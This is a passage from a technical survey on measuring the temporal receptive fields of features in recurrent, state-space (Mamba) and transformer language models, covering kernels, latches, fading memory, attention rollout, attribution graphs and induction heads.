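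In a linear recurrent layer, the state follows $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. Take the feature $w^\top h_t$, a fixed weighted sum of the state's entries. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$w^\top h_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \big(w^\top A^{\tau} B\big)\, x_{t-\tau},$$

so the kernel is $k_\tau = w^\top A^\tau B$. It follows from the weights alone and holds for any input, correlated or not.

If the state is a single number and $A = \lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the kernel is proportional to $\lambda^\tau = e^{-\tau/T}$, with the time constant

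$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln \lambda}.$$

After $T$ steps, the weight has fallen to $1/e$, or about 37%, of its initial value. For $\lambda = 0.9$ this takes 9.5 steps, and for $\lambda = 0.99$ it takes 99.5.

With more state entries, the kernel is usually a sum of such exponentials, one for each eigenvalue of $A$. For example, $0.9^\tau - 0.5^\tau$ is zero for the current input and peaks at lag 3, although both exponentials decay from lag 0. Complex eigenvalues produce damped oscillations, so the same input can raise the feature at one lag and lower it at another.

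However, eigenvalues alone can be misleading. If a state has 21 entries and shifts its contents along by one place at every step, the last entry is a copy of the input from 20 steps earlier. Yet all the eigenvalues of $A$ are zero, which would suggest no memory at all. Computing $w^\top A^\tau B$ directly is safer.

State-space models are recurrent networks built from layers of this kind. In the S4 family, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, each channel follows

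$$h_t = e^{\Delta A} h_{t-1} + \Delta\, b\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top h_t,$$

where $A$ is diagonal and the step size $\Delta$ is a learned constant. The kernel is $\Delta\, c^\top e^{\tau \Delta A}\, b$. Because $A$ is diagonal, the shifting state cannot occur and the eigenvalues are informative. But the kernel is exact only relative to the layer's own inputs. Nonlinear operations separate the layers, so the kernel of a unit in the third layer describes its dependence on the second layer's outputs, and the dependence on tokens can be quite different.

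### When gates multiply

A gated network replaces the fixed decay with one that it computes at every step. For a single state entry, $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$, and unrolling gives

$$h_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{\tau-1} a_{t-j}\Big)\, b_{t-\tau}\, x_{t-\tau}.$$

The weight of an input is now the product of all the gates since that input. If every gate is 0.9, an input at lag 3 keeps 73% of its weight. If one of the three gates is 0.01 instead, the input keeps 0.8%. Whether a word at a given distance matters can therefore depend on the words in between. Inputs also affect the gates, and the weights of the sum do not include this effect.

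*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) estimates each unit's timescale from its forget gate, which plays the role of $a_t$ in an LSTM. The timescale is $-1/\ln \bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the gate's average value over test text. In a model trained on newspaper text, the timescales best fitted an inverse gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.4. With a scale of 1, as in the paper's theory, about 97% of units would have a timescale under ten steps. The few long timescales matter because a mixture of exponentials in these proportions decays as a power law, much like the statistical dependence between words in natural text.

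For comparison, they trained the same network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before. Its timescales clustered around half a step, so the spread in the original model reflects the text it learned from. Fixing a broad range of timescales in advance lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 61.4 to 59.7, with the largest gains on rare words.

An average gate value is still a crude summary. Suppose a gate is 1 on 19 of every 20 steps and nearly 0, say $e^{-5}$, on the twentieth. Its average is 0.95, which gives a timescale of 19.6 steps, while averaging its logarithm gives 4 steps. Both methods are in use, but neither describes this unit, which keeps its whole state for 19 steps and loses nearly all of it on the twentieth.

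### Selective state-space models

Mamba, a state-space language model, computes its step size from the current token, so $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta_t$. An input at lag $\tau$ then decays by the factor

$$\exp\Big(A \sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1} \Delta_{t-j}\Big).$$

How much of the state survives depends on the accumulated step size, not the number of tokens. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a large $\Delta_t$ nearly resets the state in favour of the current token, while a small one preserves the state and adds little of the current token. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.001 keeps 37% of the state after 1,000 tokens, but a single token with a step size of 5 leaves only 0.7%. *Sessa* (2026) notes that Mamba can preserve a distant input only if $\Delta_t$ stays near zero at every step in between.

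*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that each state entry in the first Mamba decays at its own rate, but the entries in a Mamba-2 head share one rate. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of entries by angles that depend on the input, so an input's influence can change sign as well as fade.

Wang and colleagues proved that the gradient of a state-space layer's output with respect to an earlier input decays at least exponentially with distance if all the decay factors lie between 0 and 1. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the gradient fell linearly with distance, even before training. Memory can still be long, because the rate of decay depends on the largest decay factor, and a factor of 0.9999 gives a time constant of about 10,000 steps.

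They also tested the bias towards recent inputs by adding noise to part of the sequence. Networks read small photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixels and classified them after the last one. Noise in the final 32 pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, barely above chance, while noise in the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. Noise in the first 32 pixels harmed a transformer more, reducing its accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, compared with 53.5% for noise in the final 32.

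Individual channels have very different windows. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) unrolled the recurrence of a Mamba model trained on 2,000-token sequences and marked the past tokens whose weight exceeded 0.001. Some channels had short windows, while others covered the whole sequence. On a 16,000-token text, the long windows did not grow to cover the full text, because decay had accumulated over the extra tokens. *DeciMamba* (2024) had already attributed Mamba's trouble with long texts to this limit. Ye and colleagues then made the long-window channels skip tokens with a small $\Delta_t$, so that these tokens neither entered the state nor caused it to decay. Accuracy on a set of long-text tasks rose by a factor of up to 4.8, which supports the explanation.

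*Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent counts of heads by memory horizon. It defines a head's horizon by averaging the logarithm of its decay over tokens, the method that gave 4 steps in the example above. In the largest of four released models, with 1.5 billion parameters, 464 of the 1,536 heads had horizons of at least 64 tokens, and at least 303 had horizons under two tokens. The share of heads with horizons of at least 64 tokens was 28–30% in all four models.

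A horizon says nothing about the current token. For a Mamba-3 head with constant parameters and no rotation, the kernel is

$$k_0 = \lambda \Delta, \qquad k_\tau = \Delta\, \alpha^\tau \quad (\tau \ge 1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the decay and $\lambda$, here a learned number between 0 and 1, affects only lag 0. Many early heads with short horizons have a $\lambda$ close to zero, which keeps the current token out. In smaller models that Chang and colleagues trained themselves, such heads put most of their squared weight on the previous token. When they reset $\lambda$ to ½ throughout one early layer of a released model, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 9–20 percentage points, almost entirely because of the change at lag 0. Two heads with the same horizon can thus have different receptive fields, and the difference matters to the model.

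A similar division appears in the 130-million-parameter recurrent language model from *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026). Its 15 memory heads have the same design, but after training, the contents of six decayed to $1/e$ of their original strength after one to three tokens, and those of the other nine after 5 to 322. Wang did not test the model with the slow heads disabled, so it is unknown whether the model uses their long memory.

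Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. They classed a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of their value over the whole list. Setting the decay factors of these channels to zero at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect.

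Their experiments also show that the window depends on content. The model forgot more of the statements in the middle of the list when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. They attribute this to larger step sizes. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from Mamba's final state. For 256-token news texts, the reconstructions from a 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of numbers, a larger share than for any other part of speech. Some of this difference may come from the decoder, which can guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words but not a missing number.

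### A latch looks like a slow average

Gates can also make a feature act as a latch, which holds its value until a particular token arrives. For example, in text with distinct opening and closing quotation marks, a latch can track whether the current position is inside a quotation. The opening mark sets it to 1, the closing mark sets it to 0, and no other token changes it.

Suppose that each mark occurs with probability $p$ at every position, independently of the rest. An opening mark $k$ steps back determines the current value only if no mark has followed it, which has probability $(1-2p)^k$. Otherwise a later mark determines the value, and the feature is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The additive table from the section on triggered averages therefore has the entries

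$$A_k(\text{open}) = \tfrac12 (1-2p)^k, \qquad A_k(\text{close}) = -\tfrac12 (1-2p)^k,$$

and zeros for all other tokens. This is exactly the shape of a fading average with $\lambda = 1 - 2p$. In dialogue with $p = 0.05$, we would estimate a time constant of 9.5 steps. In a text with fewer quotations and $p = 0.01$, we would estimate 49.5 steps, although the feature is the same. The average forget gate of a latch is also $1 - 2p$, so the LSTM measure of timescale gives the same two numbers.

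The fit reveals the problem. The latch has a variance of ¼, and the additive part has a variance of

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{p}{2}(1-2p)^{2k} = \frac{1}{8(1-p)},$$

so it explains a share of $1/(2(1-p))$. For $p = 0.05$ this is 53%, and no amount of data will raise it.

| | Fading average, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Latch, $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect at lag $k$, relative to lag 0 | $0.9^k$ | $0.9^k$ |
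| Variance explained by one linear kernel | 100% | 53% |
| Effect left after 100 neutral tokens | 0.003% | 100% |
| Estimated time constant if $p$ falls to 0.01 | 9.5 steps | 49.5 steps |

The third row suggests a simple test, which is to place a switching token before neutral stretches of various lengths and check whether the activation fades or holds.

Adding an output curve can fix the fit without making the kernel more informative. If an opening mark is coded as $+1$, a closing mark as $-1$ and everything else as 0, the kernel $0.4^k$ always gives the most recent mark more weight than all earlier marks combined, because their weights total at most $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \ldots \approx 0.67$ times its own. A step function that outputs 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones then reproduces the latch perfectly. The kernel's time constant is only 1.1 steps, but the mark that determines the output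 may be hundreds of tokens back, because a small weight can have a large effect in an LN model with such an abrupt curve.

### Fading memory

Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, stated a condition under which a finite set of kernels is guaranteed to work. A system has fading memory if inputs that were similar recently give similar outputs now, even if they differed long ago. More precisely, there must be weights $w(\tau)$ that decrease to zero, such that for every input $u$ and tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ with

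$$\sup_{\tau \ge 0}\, w(\tau)\, |u_{t-\tau} - v_{t-\tau}| < \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; |N_t(u) - N_t(v)| < \varepsilon$$

for every other allowed input $v$, where $N_t(u)$ is the output at time $t$. The system must also follow the same rule at all times.

If the inputs are bounded, a finite Volterra series can then approximate the output to any chosen accuracy, at every time step. The series extends a linear filter with kernels for pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs:

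$$N_t(u) \approx c_0 + \sum_i c_1(i)\, u_{t-i} + \sum_{i,j} c_2(i,j)\, u_{t-i}\, u_{t-j} + \ldots$$

In discrete time, the approximation can be a polynomial in the last $M$ inputs, for some finite $M$. The theorem does not bound $M$ or the polynomial's degree, and Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from measurements.

Their counterexample is a device that outputs the highest input it has ever received. If the input is a single pulse of height 1, the output is 0 before the pulse and 1 forever after it. A system with fading memory must eventually return to its earlier output, so at some point its output will differ from the device's by at least ½.

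The same argument applies to a latch. Two texts that end in $n$ neutral tokens can be identical except for the token just before them, which is an opening mark in one and a closing mark in the other. They differ only at lag $n$, where $w(n)$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the latch outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second. So no $\delta$ works, and any finite Volterra series has a worst-case error of at least ½. *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), Boyd and Chua's companion paper, remarks that circuits with fading memory form a very wide class but exclude truly nonlinear behaviour.

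This failure concerns the worst case. If a mark always occurs within 100 tokens, a polynomial in the last 100 inputs describes the latch exactly by checking each position for an opening mark with no mark after it. But that polynomial multiplies up to 100 inputs together, and STC can detect only pairs. A finite expansion can therefore exist but be impossible to estimate without knowing in advance what to look for.

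Mamba is not a perfect latch either, because its step size is always positive, so its state always decays a little. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) attributes this decay to the need for numerical stability. But over a few thousand tokens, a channel with a tiny step size behaves much like a latch. Networks that feed their state back through a nonlinear function can hold a value indefinitely.

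### Linearising around fixed points

For such networks, one can calculate a separate kernel for each state in which the network can settle. Write the update as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and hold the input at a constant value $x^*$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ with $F(h^*, x^*) = h^*$, and one can search for such states by minimising $\|F(h, x^*) - h\|^2$ from many starting points. Near a fixed point,

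$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + G\,(x_t - x^*),$$

where $J$ and $G$ are the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state and the input. This is a linear recurrence, so a feature $w^\top h_t$ has the local kernel $w^\top J^\tau G$. Boyd and Chua note that a system has fading memory for small enough inputs if the linearised system is stable and the inputs can move it in every direction.

A one-unit network illustrates the method:

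$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

With no input, the network has fixed points at 0 and at about $\pm 0.957$. At zero, $J = 2$, so small deviations grow. At the other two, $J$ is about 0.17, which gives a time constant of roughly half a step. From $+0.957$, an input of $-1$ lowers the state to 0.72, but it climbs back to 0.95 within two more steps. An input of $-3$ takes the state to $-0.80$, and it then settles at $-0.957$.

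The effects of small inputs on the network therefore fade almost immediately, while those of large inputs last indefinitely. A local kernel or a gradient would show only the fading. A full description needs the kernel at each stable point and the inputs that move the network from one stable point to another.

Another result of Boyd and Chua gives a way to detect such features without finding the fixed points. If a system has fading memory, two copies that start in different reachable states and receive the same input must converge. Replacing the context before a shared passage, as in the experiments on *Anna Karenina*, is a version of this test. If a feature is a latch, the difference between the two copies persists through the neutral tokens and disappears at the next switching token.

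The main weakness of linearisation is that it assumes a constant input, which real text never provides. In the Mamba-3 models, Chang and colleagues found that the change in an early layer's normalised input from one token to the next was about as large as the input itself. One can use a repeated neutral token or the average input as $x^*$, but a kernel from that state may not describe the network in the middle of a sentence, so its predictions are worth checking by changing single tokens in ordinary passages, both with the latch on and with it off.

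## Transformers and windows that depend on content

Unlike a linear recurrence, an attention head has a kernel that depends on the text. We can write down the exact kernel for any one text, but averaging the kernels over many texts can produce a window that describes none of them.

### One head as a weighted sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate two things that a head does. It decides how much weight each past position gets, and it determines what information moves from there. Let $z_j$ be the model's vector at position $j$ just before the head, and let $w$ be the direction that defines the feature. The head's contribution to the feature at position $t$ is

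$$c_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} A_{t,t-\tau}\; v(z_{t-\tau}), \qquad v(z) = w^\top W_O W_V\, z,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned value and output matrices. The attention weights are

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}, \qquad s_{t,j} = z_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, z_j,$$

apart from a constant scaling of the scores $s$. The vector $W_Q z_t$ is the query and $W_K z_j$ is the key. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

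Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model on the same text, one to record all the attention weights and another with those weights held fixed. In a transformer that has only attention layers and no normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The tokens' contributions therefore add exactly, and the model has a true kernel for that text. In a full transformer, the feed-forward networks remain nonlinear, so the sum is exact only for one attention step at a time.

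In this formula, $v$ is the same function at every lag, so a head with frozen weights has a separable kernel, with one profile over content and one over lags. The York feature from earlier therefore needs two sources. The current token can supply the positive weight on "York" directly, and a head that attends to the previous token can supply the negative weight on "New". A fixed kernel describes a head well when the head strongly prefers certain relative positions. Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads in one-layer models, including one that attends to the current or the previous token.

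For other heads, the weights depend on every competing token. Suppose one of 100 tokens matches the query with a score of 6.79, and the other 99 score 0. The match gets a weight of 0.90. If a second token matches with the same score, each gets 0.47, although neither the first match nor the current token has changed.

A token can even affect the feature without contributing to the sum. Differentiating the softmax gives

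$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial s_{t,j}} = A_{t,j}\,\big(v(z_j) - c_t\big),$$

so a token with a value of zero lowers a positive contribution by drawing weight away from other tokens. Suppose two positions have weights of ½ each and values of 1 and 0. The frozen kernel credits the total of ½ entirely to the first position. But if we mask the second, the first gets all the weight and the total doubles to 1.

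### Copying and averaging have the same average window

Suppose every token has a random value of $+1$ or $-1$, and exactly one of the last 100 tokens is marked. The marked token is equally likely to be at any lag from 1 to 100. One feature copies the value of the marked token. Another averages all 100 values, regardless of which token is marked.

If we flip the value at some lag, the copying feature changes by 2 when the mark is at that lag, which happens 1% of the time, and otherwise does not change, so its average change is 0.02. The averaging feature changes by 0.02 every time. Both therefore have a flat average window with 1% of the total at each lag. The STA also has a weight of 0.01 at every lag for both features, so we cannot use it to distinguish them, even with more data.

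The features do differ in how concentrated the influence is within each sequence. Let $e_\tau$ be the absolute change in the activation when we change the input at lag $\tau$ in one particular sequence, and let $q_\tau = e_\tau / \sum_{\tau'} e_{\tau'}$ be its share of the total. The effective number of inputs is

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_\tau q_\tau^2}.$$

$n$ equals 1 if one input has all the influence and 100 if 100 inputs share it equally. The order of the steps matters because computing $n$ from the average window gives 100 for both features.

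| Feature | $n$ within a sequence | $n$ of the average window | Variance explained by one linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input 20 steps back | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Copies the marked input | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Averages 100 inputs | 100 | 100 | 100% |

A large gap between the first two columns means the window is narrow but moves from text to text. The last column is weaker evidence because a linear kernel can fail for many reasons, as it did for the latch.

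Many weak effects can inflate $n$. If one token has an effect of 1 and 99 others have effects of 0.01 each, $n$ is 3.9, even though one token dominates. It helps to report the largest share as well, which is 50% here. If two tokens are redundant, so that changing either one alone does nothing, $n$ may be undefined. Covering 100 lags takes 100 extra runs of the model for each position.

### Position codes, context length and the first token

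The score formula has no term for position, so transformers need another way to represent word order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding. The same phrase can then produce different scores at positions 20 and 800, so the kernel can depend on $t$ as well as the lag. Many newer models instead use rotary codes, which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. For a given query and key, the score then depends only on the distance between their positions.

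Absolute position can still influence a feature indirectly. At position $t$, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/t$, which later layers can use to estimate $t$. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of GPT-2 small with the position vectors multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. All five predicted text about equally well, so the rule that tokens can attend only backwards probably gives the model much of the positional information it needs.

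The length of the context matters too, because all tokens share the same total weight. In the example above, the match had a weight of 0.90 among 100 tokens. With the same score among 10,000 tokens, its weight falls to 0.08. A researcher who measured the feature only on short passages would overestimate how strongly it copies in long ones.

Many heads also put a baseline amount of attention on the first tokens of the context, which researchers call an attention sink. Averaging the raw attention weights would then make the window look very long. Multiplying each weight by the token's value corrects this. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.01 contributes 0.008, while a later word with a weight of 0.02 and a value of 1 contributes 0.02. Sinks also complicate experiments that cut off the start of a text, because another token then comes first. Keeping the same start-of-text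 token in every condition avoids this.

### Influence through intermediate positions

A token can influence a position that never attends to it. Suppose a head in layer 1 moves information from lag 60 to lag 10 with a weight of 0.8, and a head in layer 2 moves it from lag 10 to the current position with a weight of 0.5. The combined weight is 0.4, even if the current position gives lag 60 no attention in either layer. With frozen weights, the total over all such routes is

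$$\sum_m A^{(2)}_{t,m}\, A^{(1)}_{m,j}.$$

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head. These pairs contributed little in their small two-layer models. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries or keys, and so change where the later head attends. This kind of composition mattered more in those models, and no product of attention weights captures it.

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models, attend to earlier positions based on their content. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a head in an earlier layer copies information about the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Sally", the token that followed "Aunt" before, and raises its probability as the next word.

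A frozen kernel gives "Sally" nearly all the weight and the first "Aunt" almost none, but replacing that "Aunt" with "Uncle" would remove the match. The feature depends on two tokens that must match and a third whose content is copied, so pairwise methods such as STC can detect the match but can't fully describe the copying.

The text determines the lag at which an induction head attends. The usual test repeats a random sequence and measures the head's attention from each token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. That token is always at lag 999 when the sequence has 1,000 tokens, and at lag 49 when it has 50. A kernel estimated from either test would have one sharp peak and would fail on the other test.

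### Attention rollout

Attention rollout was an early attempt to trace influence through all the layers for one input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, mix the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12\big(I + \bar A^{(\ell)}\big).$$

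Row $t$ of $R$ then gives a share to each input position. Rollout was tested on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. The reference was the change in the correct answer's probability when each token in turn was replaced with a placeholder. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.71 for rollout in the last layer and 0.29 for that layer's raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, with gradients as the reference, rollout's correlation was only 0.13.

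That six-layer model let tokens attend in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a model with causal attention, rollout is biased towards the first tokens. For example, suppose a text has two tokens, and the second always divides its attention equally between them. At each layer, rollout keeps 75% of the second token's remaining share on that token and moves 25% to the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so none of that share moves back. After 12 layers, rollout assigns $1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 97\%$ to the first token, although the second token attended equally to both in every layer.

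The rows of $R$ also become more alike with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient,

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \|R_i - R_k\|_1,$$

where $R_i$ is row $i$. A coefficient of 0 means that all positions have the same profile of inputs. In the two-token example it falls to 0.03 after 12 layers. In transformers that estimate a person's age from blood measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that rows became more alike as depth increased. If the same happens in a language model, rollout loses the very differences between positions that a temporal receptive field should describe.

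A more basic fault is that rollout gives every feature at a given position and layer the same profile, because it omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative models and found large artefacts at the last two patches of an image, rather than at the beginning. The paper's own method perturbs the attention and measures the effect on the output. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, it reached a mean average precision of 73.7, compared with 23.1 for rollout.

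### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs do refer to individual features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's feed-forward networks with cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce the networks' outputs. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation, and add error terms so that the result matches the original model exactly. The connection from an active feature $s$ to a later feature $u$ then has the strength

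$$E_{s \to u} = a_s\, w_{s \to u},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to u}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two. The value of $u$ before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming connections.

Grouping these connections by source position gives a kernel for this feature in this text. But the kernel's lags can be too short, because a feature at lag 3 may summarise a whole paragraph, and the direct connection assigns all of that paragraph's influence to lag 3. Finding the original tokens requires following the graph back to the token embeddings, and many paths end in error terms, which have no inputs.

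Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model. When they switched off one feature, the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. One layer after an intervention, the change in the model and the predicted change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The predictions became considerably less accurate over further layers.

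The main limitation of these graphs is that they hold attention fixed. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku connected "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" but did not show why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for an image generator, also treats attention as constant. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the transcoders only approximate the feed-forward networks, so a graph may show only part of the mechanism.

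### Explaining the attention scores

An attention score is linear in the query vector and linear in the key vector, so it splits into terms for pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to explain where a head attends. They write the vectors at both positions as sums of SAE latents, which gives

$$s_{t,j} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(t)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b + \ldots,$$

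where $f_a(t)$ is the activation of latent $a$ at position $t$ and $d_a$ is its decoder direction. The remaining terms come from biases and SAE errors. With 100 active latents at each position, a single score has 10,000 such terms, and the method ranks them by size.

On the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads in Haiku attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When the researchers held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change less than half as many heads, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

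In a multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer attended to positions with latents for "correct answer". The window's location depends on which option is correct, so it moves when the options are reordered and can't be predicted from lags alone.

The method explains scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all other positions. Finding which of those positions matter still takes manual inspection. The basic formula also leaves out rotary position codes, which affect the score but aren't part of the model's vectors. Kamath and colleagues did not examine how position affects the "Aunt Sally" case, although position could matter in a text with two aunts.

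Several other methods address attention in different ways:

- Multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic researchers describe in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, give each feature its own mixture of the attention patterns in a layer. The mixture amounts to a window for that feature in that text.
- The release notes for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software introduced Complete Replacement Models in February 2026. These replace attention as well as the feed-forward networks with sparse features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides their graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that make an attention feature look from one position to another.
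- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* finds the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token, using one run of the original model and no replacement.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features of queries and keys without training an SAE or a probe.

These methods all explain one text or one head at a time. Getting a temporal receptive field from them still requires finding what the high-weight positions have in common across texts.

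### How retrieval depends on lag

Experiments with random word lists show what those positions often have in common. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave language models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word at the middle of the list. They measured the probability of each listed word coming next and averaged over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out the effects of the words' meanings. They counted distance from the repeated word's first occurrence, so the word immediately after it is at $+1$, which is lag 249 measured from the end of the text.

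Five of the eight models had a clear peak at $+1$ and almost flat probabilities elsewhere. People who recall a list also tend to continue with neighbouring words, but their tendency falls off gradually and extends in both directions. Of the other three models, one version of Mistral mostly repeated the same word, and the two Llama models had nearly flat probabilities.

Induction heads seem to cause much of the peak. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the probability at $+1$ was 0.071. Disabling 100 induction heads reduced it to 0.002, the value an even spread over 500 words would give, but disabling 100 random heads also reduced it, to 0.005. The contrast was clearer in the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probability was 0.014 without 100 induction heads and 0.069 without 100 random ones.

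A model with a flat curve can still be capable of retrieving by position. The instruction-tuned Llama was nearly flat on the word lists, but after ten examples of lists being repeated, it continued a new list with the right item 98% of the time. Disabling 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 90%. The same heads can therefore have a large effect in some contexts and almost none in others.

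Retrieval also depends on where the match is in the prompt. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, repeated one word several times among random words and compared the peaks after each repetition. All seven models, including three based on state-space or recurrent layers, favoured the words that had followed the repeated one. Mistral favoured later repetitions and Falcon-Mamba earlier ones, so no single curve describes how retrieval weakens with distance.

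In a harder version, the prompt contained five short episodes, 200 random words apart, and ended with the first two words of one of them. The models had to pick the third word of that episode over the third words of the others. The paper reports that retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle of the prompt, though the clearest pattern for several models was better retrieval of episodes near the end. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba had more trouble with the late episodes.

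These prompts contain no grammar or meaning, and the experiments measured predictions, not individual features. In ordinary text, a match in meaning may well outweigh distance. A research summary from Indiana University, where both studies come from, attributes the $+1$ peak to a small group of heads in later layers. But in the 2026 study, disabling induction heads in only the upper or only the lower half of the network had less effect than disabling the same number throughout, which suggests that induction heads are spread across the layers.

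### Averages aligned to a match or a boundary

Counting distance from the earlier occurrence instead of from the current position also rescues the triggered average. Let $m(t)$ be the position of the matched token for the current position $t$. The aligned table is

$$B_\delta(u) = \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid x_{m(t)+\delta} = u] - \mathbb{E}[h_t],$$

where $\delta$ is the offset from the match, $u$ is a token and both averages cover only positions that have a match. For the feature that copies the marked input, a kernel aligned to the mark has a weight of 1 at offset 0 and 0 everywhere else. It explains all of the variance, while the ordinary kernel explained 1%.

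Mistry and colleagues gave GPT-2 models the same 500 random tokens twice and averaged each head's attention by offset from the matching token. In heads with a peak at $+1$, attention decreased over later offsets with a time constant of about three tokens, and there was no gradual decrease before the match. This is a short, one-sided kernel like those neuroscientists estimate, except that it starts at the match. Models trained on Wikipedia text showed this pattern, but models trained on larger web collections often had more complicated curves.

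The rule for choosing the match must not depend on the effects being measured. If we align every sequence to the token with the largest measured effect, any feature will have a peak at offset 0, even one that averages 100 tokens with slightly unequal weights. It is safer to align to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Alternatively, we can choose the token using one set of replacement words and measure its effect using another.

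When a window follows sentence structure, as word-swap experiments showed for later layers of GPT-2, the natural reference point is the last boundary. One can average inputs by their position in the current sentence, or count lags in sentences or paragraphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* took the second approach, using attribution graphs to sum the influence of each paragraph in a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). For every question tested, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the influence than it did for a neutral request, regardless of its position in the prompt.

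It also helps to separate positions by type of context before averaging, for instance into those with and without an earlier occurrence of the current token. An induction feature has a sharp aligned kernel in the first group. In the second, the attention weights must still add up to 1, so much of the attention may go to the first token. Averaging over both groups together would make the feature look as if it copies weakly and depends on very distant tokens.

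One alignment may not be enough to describe a latent. When Kamath and colleagues changed the text to "Aunt Mary Sue" and stopped at the second "Mary", two matches led Haiku to predict "Sue". One linked "Mary" to the token after an earlier "Mary", and the other linked names of aunts and uncles to each other. A latent that depends on both matches would need a separate kernel for each, and the variance each kernel explains on new text would show how much the latent relies on that match.

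## Sparse autoencoders that give features a memory

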